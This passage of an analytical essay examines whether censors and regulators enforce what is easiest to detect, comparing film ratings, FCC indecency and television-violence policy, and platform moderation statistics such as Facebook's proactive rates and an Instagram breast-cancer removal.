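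Studios learned to suggest what they could not show. Joy had encouraged scenes from which "the sophisticated mind" could draw conclusions that everyone else would miss. In *Camille* (1936), it is hard to tell when or how Greta Garbo's character transgresses. This resembles Goodhart's law in that explicit scenes became rarer while much of their meaning survived, but the reviewers knew this was happening and often helped to arrange it.

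Maltby also suggests a commercial reason for the attention to sex. The studios most feared antitrust action against their control of distribution. Giving way on the content of films would hurt them less than giving way on how they divided the profits, so Hays steered public disputes towards content. On this account, sexual content became prominent because conceding it did the studios little harm, regardless of whether it was easy to detect.

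Commercial interests also affected political films. In 1936 MGM abandoned *It Can't Happen Here*, an adaptation of Sinclair Lewis's novel, after spending $200,000 on the rights. The MPAA says Breen used the Code's protection of foreign nations to shut down this and other anti-Nazi films. Maltby attributes MGM's decision to its dependence on foreign markets, and neither source attributes the film's abandonment to how easily its content could be detected.

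### From the Code to ratings

The Supreme Court extended free-speech protection to films in 1952, and by the end of that decade studios were making hits that flouted the Code. In 1966 Jack Valenti, the MPAA's new president, had a heated debate over the word "screw" in *Who's Afraid of Virginia Woolf?*, which ended with the substitute "hump the hostess". Two years later Valenti replaced the Code with four ratings: G for general audiences, M for mature audiences, R for films that under-17s could see only with an adult, and X for films they could not see at all. M became GP in 1970 and PG in 1972. In theory, filmmakers could show whatever they liked if they accepted the rating.

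In *The Contemporary Movie Rating System in America*, Renold describes three months as a student intern on the ratings board in 1971. In that time the board rated 107 films, and filmmakers cut 48 of them to its specifications to get a milder rating. An X could cost a film half its potential revenue, so they had good reason to make the cuts.

The board had no fixed standards until its chairman, the psychiatrist Aaron Stern, introduced precise ones, citing a mandate from Valenti and the studio heads. Any depiction of sexual intercourse meant an X, any nudity meant at least an R, and the word "fuck" could not appear in a G or GP film. The board enforced these rules without regard to context. *Journey Through Rosebud*, a tame film about American Indians, received an X for about ten seconds of nude lovemaking shot through a gauze-like filter, and dropped two categories after the scene was removed.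 *Buck and the Preacher* initially received an R for a single shot of bare buttocks. *Going Home* broke none of the new rules and received a GP, although a small child in it watches his father murder his mother and later, as a youth, rapes his prospective stepmother.

This is the strongest evidence in the film record for the measurability claim. Stern became chairman with a declared concern about violence in GP films and a promise to make the ratings less vulnerable to studio pressure. Firm rules could help with that pressure, as Theodore Porter's argument about distrusted institutions would predict, but the rules that Renold lists covered only sex and language. The system was therefore strictest about what was easiest to specify, despite Stern's concern about violence.

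This evidence is limited because Renold was an unhappy insider who resigned early, and because moral convention could also explain why the rules concerned sex. The board had no rule that applied automatically to violence, but it did not ignore it. It demanded cuts to the violence in *Dirty Harry* and *Straw Dogs*, and Stern insisted on an X for the political allegory *Black Jesus* after members became uneasy about the intensity of its violence.

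Violence led to the next major change. In 1984 parents complained about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a priest tears a beating heart from a man's chest. Its director, Steven Spielberg, raised the problem with Valenti, and the association added PG-13 between PG and R. In 1990 it replaced the X rating, which pornographers had adopted as a brand, with NC-17.

### How the present rules work

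Today's raters are parents with no other ties to the film industry. They watch a film together, vote privately, discuss it and agree on the rating they believe most American parents would choose. A filmmaker can recut the film or appeal the rating, but appeals are rare. In 2017 the board rated 563 films, and filmmakers appealed five of the ratings and won one appeal.

The Motion Picture Association's *Classification and Rating Rules* (2020) are most exact about swearing. A single use of one of the "harsher sexually-derived words" as an expletive initially requires at least a PG-13. More than one requires an R, as does a single use in a sexual sense. But the raters can choose PG-13 by a two-thirds vote if they think most parents would accept that rating because of the context or because the words are inconspicuous.

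A film that uses a strong swear word once is rated at least PG-13. A second use makes the default rating R, and six of nine raters would have to vote to keep the film at PG-13. Such votes are controversial. When an edited version of the documentary *Bully* received a PG-13 with three uses of the word, the head of the Parents Television Council said that moving the yardstick from one to three "essentially removes the yardstick altogether".

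Any drug use has a similar default rating of at least PG-13. A theme alone cannot raise a film's rating above PG-13, although the way the film depicts it can lead to an R or NC-17. A film can therefore discuss suicide or racism at length and remain open to unaccompanied teenagers. In 1931, by contrast, Lord wanted to keep some subjects off the screen however delicately a film treated them.

One reason the rules offer for the limit on theme is that raters are not supposed to "prescribe socially-appropriate values". Once an industry has promised not to censor ideas, it can defend judging what a film depicts more easily than judging its subject, even if both are equally easy to recognise. The limit therefore does not necessarily show that visible content has crowded out meaning.

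*Common Descriptor Elements*, the board's guide to the phrases printed beside each rating, shows how the wording for nudity differs from the wording for violence:

| Rating | Nudity | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| G | None | Generally none; if any, comic or very mild, and nobody is hurt |
| PG | Brief and never sexual; usually a bare backside | Mild; little gunfire, and bullets generally do not visibly hit characters |
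| PG-13 | Brief or infrequent; may include breasts; very rarely full-frontal | Some realism or frequent scenes, but generally not both realistic and pervasive or extreme; little lingering on injuries |
| R | Generally any nudity linked to sex; possibly one brief full-frontal view | More realistic, usually with evident injuries; may include torture or dismemberment |
| NC-17 | Genitals in great detail, or frequent full-frontal nudity | Very realistic and possibly exceptionally graphic or brutal |

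Raters can judge nudity largely by which body parts appear and whether the scene is sexual. They must judge violence by deciding what counts as "realistic", "extreme" or "lingering", and sensible people could disagree about all three.

Violence does have one visible mark, blood. Horror violence can appear in a PG-13 film if there is little or no blood, while "bloody" violence generally leads to an R. A studio that wants a PG-13 can therefore keep a gunfight and remove the wounds, though this probably does not make the scene less harmful to a 13-year-old. Measurability seems to have influenced which proxy the raters use for violence, as it did with the body count in Vietnam.

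### What researchers found in the films

Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer (2010), in *The Effectiveness of the Motion Picture Association of America's Rating System*, tested the results of these rules by coding 855 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2006 for how explicit the sex and violence were. Both became more explicit after the ratings began. The ratings separated films by sexual content better than by violence, and standards loosened over time only for violence. Films that would once have received an R for violence increasingly received a PG-13, while only R-rated films became more sexually explicit than films had been before 1968. Ratings still correlated significantly with the explicitness of both sex and violence, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the study.

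In 2004, Kimberly Thompson and Fumie Yokota had reached a different conclusion about sex. They examined 1,906 films released from 1992 to 2003, using content scores from two review services for parents, Kids-in-Mind and Screen It. On average, films with a given rating contained more violence, sex and profanity at the end of the period than at the beginning. The two studies covered different years and measured content differently, so they could both be right, but because they disagree, it is risky to say that standards loosened only for violence.

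Ron Leone's findings mostly agree with those of Nalkur, Jamieson and Romer. In 2002 Leone compared R-rated films with their longer NC-17 or unrated versions to see what filmmakers had removed to get the milder rating. He found that the board was harder on sex than on violence. In 2011 Leone and Laurie Barowski compared PG-13 films from 1988, 1997 and 2006 and found that violence had increased but sex, nudity and swearing had not.

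Studies of guns are particularly useful because a gun is about as easy to recognise as a naked body. Brad Bushman, Patrick Jamieson and colleagues (2013) divided 945 top-grossing films from 1950 to 2012 into five-minute segments and recorded which segments contained violence. Gun violence in PG-13 films had more than tripled since 1985, and by 2012 it exceeded the level in R-rated films. Daniel Romer and colleagues extended the series to 2015 and found that PG-13 films still contained more gun violence than R-rated films. Both teams share members with the 2010 study, so the findings are not fully independent.

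Raters may have grown used to violence, as audiences did, but that cannot by itself explain why standards loosened more for violence than for sex. Romer and colleagues tested a similar effect in 2014 by showing 1,000 parents a series of violent or sexual film clips. After the first violent clip, parents thought viewers should be about 17 to see the film. By the sixth, they had lowered the age to about 14. They lowered it by almost exactly as much for sex. Firm rules may have kept the standards for nudity and swearing in place, while looser wording on violence allowed the standards for it to drift.

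### Targets and consistency

Detectability therefore explains fairly well how consistently raters apply their standards, but it explains much less well what the industry chose to regulate. Smoking is the clearest counterexample. Cigarettes were always easy to see, yet neither the 1927 list nor the Production Code mentioned them. The association made smoking a factor in ratings only in 2007, after years of pressure from health campaigners. Its guide now covers even cigarette butts in an ashtray, and in 2010 the board warned parents that *Alice in Wonderland* contained "a smoking caterpillar". Public concern, not better detection, led to the rule, and ease of detection then allowed it to be very detailed.

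Parents' opinions also explain some of the ratings' targets. In a 2018 survey that Nielsen conducted for the MPAA, 79% of 1,559 parents were extremely or very concerned about their children seeing graphic sex scenes, compared with 60% for graphic violence. A board that tried to reflect parents' views would be stricter about sex even if both were equally easy to judge. However, these parents had lived with the ratings all their lives, which may have influenced what they worried about.

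The survey fits less well with the rule on swearing. Only 56% of the parents were as concerned about the "F-word", slightly fewer than for graphic violence, yet swearing is the subject with a numerical limit. Parents' concern might explain why swearing is on the list, but swearing probably has the strictest rule because it is easy to count.

A limit on shootings would be almost as easy to apply, as the researchers who counted gun violence have shown. The industry had a simple rule about guns in 1938, so the difficulty of detecting shootings can't explain why the present rules lack one. Money is a more likely reason. PG-13 admits teenagers without an adult, and a strict limit on gunfire would push many action films into the R category. Romer argued in *The MPAA ratings for violence and sex* that the system seemed "primarily useful for the industry itself", which would explain why it doesn't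 limit gun violence even though anyone can count it.

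## The record of broadcast standards

Film raters work for the industry whose films they rate, but American broadcast stations also answer to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses them and can fine them. The FCC has fined stations over a few seconds of nudity but has no rule against showing a shooting, however long or bloody. Yet researchers counted violent acts on television for decades, so the measurability claim is harder to reconcile with broadcasting than with film.

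### The broadcasters' own code

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), the stations' trade body, introduced a Television Code in 1952. Like Hollywood's Production Code, it combined rules about visible things with rules about meaning. Stations had to avoid costumes and camera angles that emphasised anatomy, as well as horror for its own sake and stories that made crime attractive. A station that ignored the Code risked losing only its on-screen seal of approval.

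In 1975, under pressure from the FCC's chairman, the networks and the NAB agreed to keep programmes unsuitable for children out of the early evening. This "family viewing" policy covered violence as well as sex, and producers had to work out what was unsuitable. A federal judge ruled in 1976 that the government's pressure had violated the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech, but an appeals court later set the ruling aside on other grounds.

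The Code's most exact rules limited advertising, for example by capping the minutes of commercials in each hour. These rules were the easiest to check, but they also affected the price of advertising, and the Justice Department sued over them in 1979 as a restraint on competition. The suit led the NAB to give up the whole Code by 1983.

### Words, body parts and seconds

U.S. federal law forbids broadcasting "obscene, indecent, or profane language". In the Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2012), Justice Anthony Kennedy noted that regulators had been able to act against indecent broadcasts since 1927 but did not begin until the 1970s. Ease of detection cannot explain the delay, because swear words were as easy to hear in 1940 as in 1975, though stations may also have aired fewer things that regulators would object to in the early years.

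Each of the main decisions since then combined something the FCC could point to with something it had to judge:

| Decision | What the FCC could point to | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| George Carlin's radio monologue "Filthy Words" (upheld 1978) | Seven words, repeated over 12 minutes in the early afternoon | Whether they were patently offensive in a broadcast that children might hear |
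| Guidance to stations (2001) | Any reference to sexual or excretory organs or activities | How explicit the material was, whether it dwelt on its subject, and whether it pandered or aimed to shock |
| Golden Globe Awards (2004) | One swear word, used once | Whether a word used for emphasis was sexual and patently offensive |
| Super Bowl halftime show (fined 2006) | A breast, for nine-sixteenths of a second | Whether shock value outweighed brevity |
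| *NYPD Blue* (fined 2008) | Buttocks for about seven seconds, and briefly the side of a breast | Whether the scene was patently offensive despite its length |

*FCC v. Pacifica* began when a father complained about hearing Carlin's monologue on an afternoon broadcast, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Federal Communications Commission v. Pacifica Foundation (1978)*. The FCC reasoned from nuisance law, which, as the U.S. Supreme Court recorded, generally redirects behaviour instead of prohibiting it. The present rule accordingly allows indecent programmes between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., so regulators can settle many cases by the time of broadcast, without considering context.

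For nine years after *Pacifica* the FCC brought no indecency cases, because it read the ruling as covering little more than broadcasts like Carlin's. In 1987 it decided that this reading was too narrow and that it would consider the full context of a broadcast instead of relying on an index of forbidden words or pictures. The new standard was harder to check than the old one, so regulators do not always drift towards whatever is easiest to check.

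The FCC's *Industry Guidance On the Commission's Case Law Interpreting 18 U.S.C. § 1464* (2001) shows how much indecency rulings could depend on context. National Public Radio aired a wiretap recording in which the gangster John Gotti used "fuck" or "fucking" ten times in seven sentences, which the FCC found acceptable in a genuine news report. A San Diego station played a song that described sex entirely through the names of chocolate bars and other sweets, which the FCC found indecent. A program that searched for swear words would have got both cases wrong. The FCC also allowed full frontal nudity in *Schindler's List*, a film about the Holocaust, and explicit anatomical models in a televised sex-education class.

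Context mattered only at the second step, however. Material first had to describe or depict sexual or excretory organs or activities, so a depiction of a murder could not meet the test on that basis, however offensive viewers found it. The commissioners also disagreed about whether the standard was hard to apply. Tristani (2001), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Gloria Tristani*, called its supposed vagueness a "myth" and blamed lax enforcement.

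The FCC came closest to a mechanical rule in the Golden Globes case. In January 2003, the singer Bono accepted an award on live television and called it "really, really fucking brilliant". The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *"Golden Globe" swearing incident not indecent, FCC finds* (2003) reported that the FCC's staff decided the remark was not indecent because it did not describe sexual organs or activities. The Parents Television Council, a campaign group, appealed, and in 2004 the commissioners reversed their staff, holding that the word had a sexual connotation in any context. The ruling replaced a judgment about what the speaker meant with a check for a word, much as the measurability claim predicts.

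The reversal came weeks after the Super Bowl, when Justin Timberlake tore away part of Janet Jackson's costume in front of almost 90 million viewers. CBS had put a five-second delay on the sound to catch swearing, but not on the picture. The FCC fined 20 CBS stations the maximum of $27,500 each, $550,000 in all. In *CBS Corporation v. Federal Communication Commission* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit threw out the fine because the FCC had excused fleeting material for nearly three decades and had not explained its change of policy. The court rejected the penalty again in 2011, after the Supreme Court had sent the case back.

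The *NYPD Blue* fines were larger in total, about $1.24 million across 45 ABC stations. The FCC fined stations in the Central and Mountain time zones, where the episode had aired an hour before the 10 p.m. boundary. Yet the European Audiovisual Observatory pointed out that the FCC had once described 30 seconds of nude buttocks on ABC as "very brief" and taken no action. The FCC had exact durations for both broadcasts but had never set a limit.

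In 2012 the Supreme Court set aside the FCC's indecency rulings against ABC and Fox, which had broadcast two celebrities swearing during awards shows, because the stations had lacked fair notice that a momentary word or image could break the law. The Court did not decide whether the indecency policy violated the First Amendment, and it left the FCC free to change the policy. The ruling did not end enforcement over brief images. In 2015 the FCC proposed a $325,000 fine against a Virginia station for about three seconds of explicit video in a newscast.

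### Complaints as a measure of public concern

FCC staff rely on complaints about indecency and do not monitor broadcasts for it. The 2001 guidance generally required complainants to supply a tape, a transcript or significant excerpts, along with the date, time and station. That would be far easier for a viewer who objected to a swear word than for one who objected to the way a series made revenge look admirable over a whole season.

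Indecency complaints to the FCC rose from fewer than 350 a year in 2000 and 2001 to about 14,000 in 2002 and more than 240,000 in 2003. The FCC's chairman, Michael Powell, gave these figures to senators in February 2004 as evidence of growing public outrage. Ten months later, the trade magazine *Mediaweek* reported that the Parents Television Council (PTC) had filed 99.8% of the 2003 complaints.

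Many writers have repeated that percentage. Overlawyered's *A machine built for complaining* (2004) credits it to an article by Todd Shields in the magazine's issue of 6 December 2004. The text in Outside the Beltway's *Activists Dominate Content Complaints* attributes it to an FCC estimate that the magazine had obtained. The figure is therefore the FCC's own estimate, as a journalist reported it, and covers one year. A forum copy of the article, titled *Lone activist group submits 99.8% of FCC complaints*, shows that it gave 99.9% for 2004 up to early October, excluding complaints about Janet Jackson. Crooks and Liars (2004) omitted that exclusion and gave 99.9% as the share of all complaints.

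If the estimate is right, everyone else filed about 480 complaints in 2003, not many more than the total for 2000, and Powell's figures mainly reflected how well one organisation could mobilise its supporters. This does not prove that the public was indifferent, because a real person may have been behind each form letter. The PTC also disputed the counting method, protesting that the FCC was undercounting by lumping complaints together. The FCC changed its method, though Next TV's *PTC Drives Spike In Smut Gripes* reports that the FCC also needed to keep up with new ways of filing. After the Super Bowl, the FCC claimed more than 542,000 complaints, while CBS said that over 85% were forms from interest groups and that some individual complaints appeared up to 37 times.

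These counts probably influenced which broadcasts the FCC examined more than what it decided about them. In March 2006 the agency ruled on 51 programmes and advertisements in one day, according to Radio World's *A Closer Look at the New Assault on Indecency and Profanity*. That month it also proposed a record $3.6 million fine over the CBS drama *Without a Trace*. Technology Liberation Front's *WSJ article on FCC indecency complaints* (2006) recounts that the Wall Street Journal obtained the complaints about the show and found that all but three appeared to be computer-generated form letters. But the FCC also denied 21 PTC complaints in one order, and a single complaint had been enough to start the Carlin case.

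Campbell's warning about numbers used for social decisions fits this episode well. Once officials treated the number of complaints as a sign of public feeling, campaigners had good reason to generate more complaints.

The PTC also campaigned against violence. In a statement attached to the FCC's *Violent Television Programming And Its Impact On Children* (2007), Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein cited the group's finding that violence grew by 45% in the 8 p.m. hour and by 167% in the 10 p.m. hour between 1998 and 2006. But the FCC had no rule allowing it to fine a station for a violent scene, so the PTC could bring cases only about sex and language.

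### Decades of counting violence

The communications researcher George Gerbner began counting television violence in 1967, initially for a presidential commission on the causes of violence. His team usually recorded a week of network drama each year, including prime time and weekend children's programmes. Coders looked for physical force that hurt or killed someone, or compelled someone to act under threat of being hurt or killed. They included comic violence and accidents, reasoning that every accident in fiction is there because someone chose to write it.

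Gerbner combined the results into a violence index:

index = P + 2A + 2H + V + K

P is the percentage of programmes containing violence, A is the number of violent episodes per programme, and H is the number per hour. V is the percentage of leading characters who commit or suffer violence, and K is the percentage who kill or are killed. In a hypothetical season with P = 80, A = 5, H = 6, V = 60 and K = 10, the index is 80 + (2 × 5) + (2 × 6) + 60 + 10 = 172.

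The counts changed fairly little across the 1970s and 1980s. Most prime-time dramas contained violence, at around five or six acts an hour, and children's weekend programmes had roughly 20. Network researchers objected to the inclusion of slapstick and accidents, the small samples and the arbitrary weights. Their objection to the weights had merit. In the invented season, one fewer violent episode per hour would offset a rise of two percentage points in the share of characters involved in killing, and nobody had shown that the two were equally harmful. The critics disputed what the index meant, but few of them doubted that people could count violent acts.

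The National Television Violence Study answered several of these objections. Researchers at four universities sampled 23 broadcast and cable channels over three seasons from 1994 to 1997, covering about 2,700 programmes a year that aired between 6 a.m. and 11 p.m. They defined violence as an overt depiction of a credible threat of force, or the actual use of force, "intended to physically harm an animate being or group of beings". The definition also covered the visible results of off-screen violence, but it excluded most accidents because it required intent.

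About 60% of the programmes contained violence each year. The coders also recorded context, including whether the attacker was attractive, whether the victim visibly suffered and whether anyone punished the violence. The team chose these features because earlier experiments suggested that they changed the risk to viewers. In nearly three-quarters of violent scenes the attacker went unpunished, and fewer than one violent programme in 20 had a strong anti-violence theme. Trained coders could record much of the context that lawyers often call impossible to define, although this took far more work than identifying nudity.

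Simple counts of violent acts could still give absurd results. In its comments to the FCC, the NAB cited a college survey that had found 19 violent acts in Disney's *The Little Mermaid* and only 12 in Alfred Hitchcock's *North by Northwest*. By that measure, an agency would have had more reason to move the cartoon to a later hour than to move the thriller.

### The V-chip and the labels

In 1996, Congress responded to concern about television violence by requiring new American televisions to contain a V-chip, a circuit that reads a code in the broadcast signal and blocks programmes above a level the parent has chosen. The requirement applied from January 2000 to sets with screens of 13 inches or more. The industry designed the ratings, which run from TV-Y (for all children) to TV-MA (for adults). A rating may also carry letters for violence (V), fantasy violence in children's shows (FV),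 sexual content (S), suggestive dialogue (D) and strong language (L). Networks rate their own programmes, and news and sport generally carry no rating.

Few parents used the chip. In a 2004 survey of 1,001 parents by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research organisation, 15% had tried it. Only 12% knew that FV indicated violence, while 8% thought it meant "family viewing". In an Annenberg Public Policy Center study, only 27% of the parents could work out how to program the chip.

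The labels were also unreliable. Dale Kunkel and colleagues (2002) found that 68% of prime-time network shows without an L contained adult language, in an average of nearly three scenes per show. Most shows containing violence, sexual behaviour or sexual dialogue also lacked the matching letter. Barbara Kaye and Barry Sapolsky (2004) found more coarse language in TV-PG shows than in TV-14 shows, the stricter category. The PTC examined 638 shows from 2003 and 2004 and reported that 81% of CBS's TV-14 shows with sexual dialogue had no D. Some of these omissions may reflect a high threshold for applying a label rather than carelessness. Commissioner Deborah Taylor Tate explained that a network leaves off the V if it considers the violence less than "moderate".

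Strong language is the easiest of these to detect, since anyone with a transcript can search for it, yet networks often failed to label it. The economist James Hamilton argued that networks had a commercial reason to label too little, because programmes with more restrictive ratings earned less from advertising. If he is right, better detection alone would not have fixed the labels.

### The 2007 report on violence

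In March 2004, the month after the Super Bowl, 39 members of the House of Representatives asked the FCC to study television violence. They wanted to know what harm it did to children, whether the government could restrict it, and whether the FCC could write a constitutional definition of "excessively violent programming".

The FCC answered in April 2007 that defining violent programming would be difficult but possible. Most of the proposals either covered too much or relied on disgust. One broadcaster suggested using the National Television Violence Study's definition, and the NAB replied that this would restrict classics such as *Gunsmoke*. The campaign group Morality in Media proposed adding "outrageously offensive or outrageously disgusting violence" to the indecency rule. The group's test would cover a close-up of a scalping but not a cowboy shoot-out.

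The FCC's own suggestion also borrowed from the indecency rule. It said a definition might cover force against a living being that was "patently offensive" in context, which would include whether weapons were present and whether the violence was extensive, graphic or realistic. It left the drafting to Congress. Adelstein complained that the FCC had spent three years on the question only to shift the responsibility to Congress, and that nobody could tell from its answer whether *Law & Order* would have to move to a later hour. The chairman, Kevin Martin, was more optimistic, arguing that if the industry could define violence well enough to label it, Congress could define it well enough to restrict when it aired.

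The FCC urged action and gave Congress several options, including confining violent programmes to late evening, as with indecency, and letting cable customers buy channels individually so that families could avoid the violent ones. It also discussed mandatory ratings but doubted that they would ever be accurate enough. The Lawrence Journal-World's *FCC sets framework for regulating TV violence in report to Congress* described these as suggestions rather than specific recommendations.

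In 2006 Congress raised the maximum fine for broadcasting indecency tenfold, to $325,000. But it did not adopt any limit on violent programmes, and in 2008 it told the FCC to study newer blocking technology instead.

### Why no comparable enforcement followed

A defender of the measurability claim could say that researchers had counted violent acts, while a regulator needed to identify harmful violence, which is much harder. The *Little Mermaid* result supports this argument. But the FCC faced the same problem with nudity, as *Schindler's List* shows, and still regulated sex by judging context case by case.

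Disputed evidence of harm explains less than one might expect. The FCC agreed with the Surgeon General that there was strong evidence of a short-term increase in children's aggression, but acknowledged many unanswered questions about lasting effects. In his statement, Martin called the evidence on causation inconclusive. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman, whose review the industry cited, concluded that the studies did not show that screen violence made people aggressive. Child-health groups replied that the film industry had paid Freedman. The sociologist Michael Males objected that laboratory experiments used proxies for aggression such as hitting inflatable dolls and popping balloons.

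In 1995 a federal appeals court upheld a rule confining indecent broadcasts to late-night hours, without requiring scientific proof that such programmes harmed children. It held that the government's interest in children's welfare went beyond "clinically measurable injury". Researchers had produced far more evidence about violence, but regulators acted on sexual content, for which courts demanded less evidence.

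Industry interest better explains part of the difference. Adelstein noted that six of the ten most-watched broadcast shows in one week of March 2007 contained graphic violence. A strict limit would have disrupted the networks' most valuable hours, while cutting seven seconds from a police drama would have cost ABC almost nothing. The industry could also benefit from paying for measurement, since a careful count may be an acceptable substitute for a rule. The cable companies' trade body funded the National Television Violence Study after Senator Paul Simon pressed the industry to monitor itself or risk legislation. The sponsors' contracts kept news, sport and religious programmes out of the sample.

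Constitutional law probably mattered most. The indecency rule had a statute behind it and, after 1978, a Supreme Court decision. Restrictions on violence had neither, and the Court had held in 1948 that the First Amendment protected stories of crime and bloodshed. Comparing broadcast with cable helps isolate the influence of law. Nudity is as easy to detect on subscription cable channels as on broadcast television, but the FCC enforces its indecency rule against broadcasters and not against these channels.

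Law is partly tied to measurability, though, because courts strike down restrictions on speech that are too vague. In 1976 a federal court in Tennessee rejected a local ban on "excess violence" in films because it gave officials almost no objective guidance. The judge Harry Edwards and the legal scholar Mitchell Berman argued in 1995 that any rule on television violence precise enough to survive in court would leave too much violence untouched to achieve its purpose. The film raters' attention to blood has the same weakness, since it leaves bloodless gunfights in PG-13 films.

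Courts applied this demand for precision unevenly. They had upheld the FCC's definition of indecency against claims that it was vague, though "patently offensive" is hardly more exact than "excess violence". In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and refused to treat violence as it had treated sex. Congress never passed a rule against patently offensive violence on broadcast television, so the Court never had to decide whether that wording would be clear enough.

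## Enforcement figures from online platforms

Large online platforms receive complaints, as the FCC does, but since the mid-2010s they have also used programs that scan posts before anyone reports them. Facebook has published figures on this work since 2018. Readers can use them to compare an easily detected harm with one that is harder to detect, at a single company whose rules banned both.

### Skin, limbs and trained networks

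*Finding Naked People* (Fleck, Forsyth and Bregler, 1996) described a nudity detector that worked in two stages. The first looked for skin, which has a narrow range of hues and little texture. If skin-coloured regions covered at least 30% of a picture, the second stage searched them for long, straight shapes, joined these into possible limbs, and tried to assemble the limbs into hips or a trunk with thighs. It rejected arrangements that a human skeleton could not produce. If any assembly remained, the program labelled the picture nude.

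*Finding Naked People* describes a program for detecting nudity that was tested on 138 pictures of naked people and 1,401 other pictures. It found 52% of the nudes and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the other pictures, sometimes because it mistook wood, animal skin or bread for human skin. In a larger test, which Fleck and Forsyth describe on a web page with the same title, it found 43% of the nudes.

The program would have done much worse on a real website, where nudes would be rarer than in the first test, in which they made up 9% of the pictures. If only one picture in 1,000 were nude, the program would find 52 of the 100 nudes among 100,000 pictures and raise about 3,400 false alarms.

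Fleck and colleagues wrote that the growth of the internet had created demand for programs that search pictures by content. They picked nudity because nude pictures often lacked adequate text labels, but a program could find them from "simple visual cues". Ease of detection therefore influenced what they worked on, as the measurability claim predicts. However, they were also testing a general method for recognising jointed bodies, and later work turned to horses.

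By 2016, engineers were training neural networks on labelled pictures instead of writing rules about limbs. That September, Yahoo released an open network that scores pictures for "not safe for work" content. The Register (2016) reported that Yahoo's engineers knew of no earlier open model, though website and search companies had already spent heavily on private ones, according to BigDATAwire's *Yahoo Shares Algorithm for Identifying 'NSFW' Images* (2016). Other open detectors, such as NudeNet, followed.

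Labelled examples of nudity were plentiful. BigDATAwire repeated an estimate that pornography made up 4% to 30% of the internet, a wide range, but even 4% would be an enormous supply. A picture's presence on a pornographic site also serves as a rough label for what it shows. People checking the labels do not need to understand the language of a post or the politics behind it. Getting the pictures legitimately was harder, and the review of 153 papers found that computer scientists often collected them without the subjects' consent.

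Having many examples did not settle what counted as unsafe. Yahoo acknowledged in its documentation that defining such material "is subjective", as quoted in *Image Synthesis from Yahoo's open_nsfw*. In its *open_nsfw* instructions, Yahoo advised developers to build a test set that matched their own definition and then choose a threshold. Yahoo could therefore release a widely usable detector without resolving disagreement over the definition.

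### Facebook's first figures

Facebook initially relied on word filters and user reports. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A* with Mike Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, Facebook began using AI in 2015 to find images of nudity, illegal goods and other prohibited content. By 2016 its programs were reporting more offensive photos than its users were.

On a call with analysts in April 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, accepted that it was fair to criticize the company for enforcing its nudity rules better than its hate speech rules. He explained that it is "much easier to make an AI system that can detect a nipple" than to determine what counts as hate speech, VentureBeat reported. He expected progress and said these were "not unsolvable problems".

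Schroepfer later explained more fully that a program can recognise a naked body without understanding language or culture, but the meaning of a sentence can change within days. "I wish you were in the mosque" would probably have meant nothing a week before the 2019 shootings at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, but a week after them it could have been a terrible thing to say.

Three weeks after Zuckerberg's remark, Facebook published its first enforcement figures. They included the *proactive rate*, the share of the posts Facebook acted on that it had found before any user reported them. The figures below cover January to March 2018 and come from *Facebook Removed 2.5 Million Pieces of Hate Speech in the First Quarter* (Reisinger, 2018) and *Facebook* (Liedtke, 2018). The third row follows from the first two.

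| | Nudity and sexual activity | Graphic violence | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts acted on | 21 million | 3.4 million | 2.5 million |
| Proactive rate | 96% | 86% | 38% |
| Posts that users reported first | about 0.8 million | about 0.5 million | about 1.6 million |
| Estimated views per 10,000 that included it | 7 to 9 | 22 to 27 | no estimate |

Facebook acted on more than eight times as many nudity posts as hate speech posts, but among posts that users reported first, hate speech outnumbered nudity by nearly two to one. The difference shows how much the totals depended on automated detection. Hate speech was not necessarily more common, because users had little chance to report nudity that a program had already removed.

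Ease of detection helps explain how thoroughly Facebook enforced each rule, but it cannot explain what the company chose to prohibit, since its rules banned both kinds of post. Ease of detection also explained the consistency of film ratings better than it explained what they targeted.

### What the counts leave out

A count of removals can rise because detection improves, people post more harmful material, or the rules become stricter. Facebook acted on nearly three times as much graphic violence in early 2018 as in the previous quarter. According to Liedtke, the company attributed this partly to better detection and partly to users posting more images from places such as Syria.

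The proactive rate is flawed in a different way, because it excludes posts that nobody caught. Suppose users publish 1,000 hateful posts, a program finds 190, and users report another 10. The proactive rate is 95%, although 800 hateful posts remain. If half of the users who reported posts stop reporting, the rate rises to 97% and five more posts stay up.

A *prevalence* estimate measures how often people still see violating content after enforcement. The company samples the content that people viewed, including material its programs missed, and calculates the share of views that included a violation. Widely viewed posts therefore count for more. In early 2018, Facebook acted on six times as many nudity posts as graphic violence posts, yet its users saw graphic violence about three times as often as nudity. Effective removal of nudity may have contributed to that difference.

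Estimates of prevalence still depend on people agreeing about what they see. Facebook could estimate the prevalence of nudity in its first report. Hate speech was harder to detect, and Facebook did not publish an estimate for it until November 2020, when it reported 10 or 11 views of hate speech in every 10,000.

Prevalence estimates can change when reviewers change how they label content, even for nudity, which is supposed to be the easiest harm to agree on. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the prevalence of nudity on Instagram at 0.09% to 0.11% in late 2025, up from 0.06% to 0.07% a quarter earlier. Meta attributed this apparent rise of about half to new training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples.

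### The breast cancer post

None of these measures shows how often a platform removes posts it should have left up. In October 2020 an Instagram user in Brazil posted a pink image containing eight photographs of breast cancer symptoms, five of which showed women's nipples. A program trained to identify nudity removed the post, although Facebook's rules, which also applied to Instagram, expressly allowed nipples to be shown for breast cancer awareness.

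The user took the case to the Oversight Board, the body Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, Facebook's systems had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", written in Portuguese at the top of the image. The company restored the post in December, after the Board selected the case and the October awareness campaign had ended. Facebook then argued that the Board should drop the case and should in any event judge the outcome, not the method.

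The Board refused, and in January 2021 it ruled against the company. It reasoned that because the rules treated women's nipples differently from men's, an inaccurate program's mistakes would disproportionately affect women.

The program correctly detected nipples in the picture but wrongly classified the post as breaking the rules. Nudity was easy to police partly because the program could run without accounting for the exceptions, so users had posts flagged that the rules allowed.

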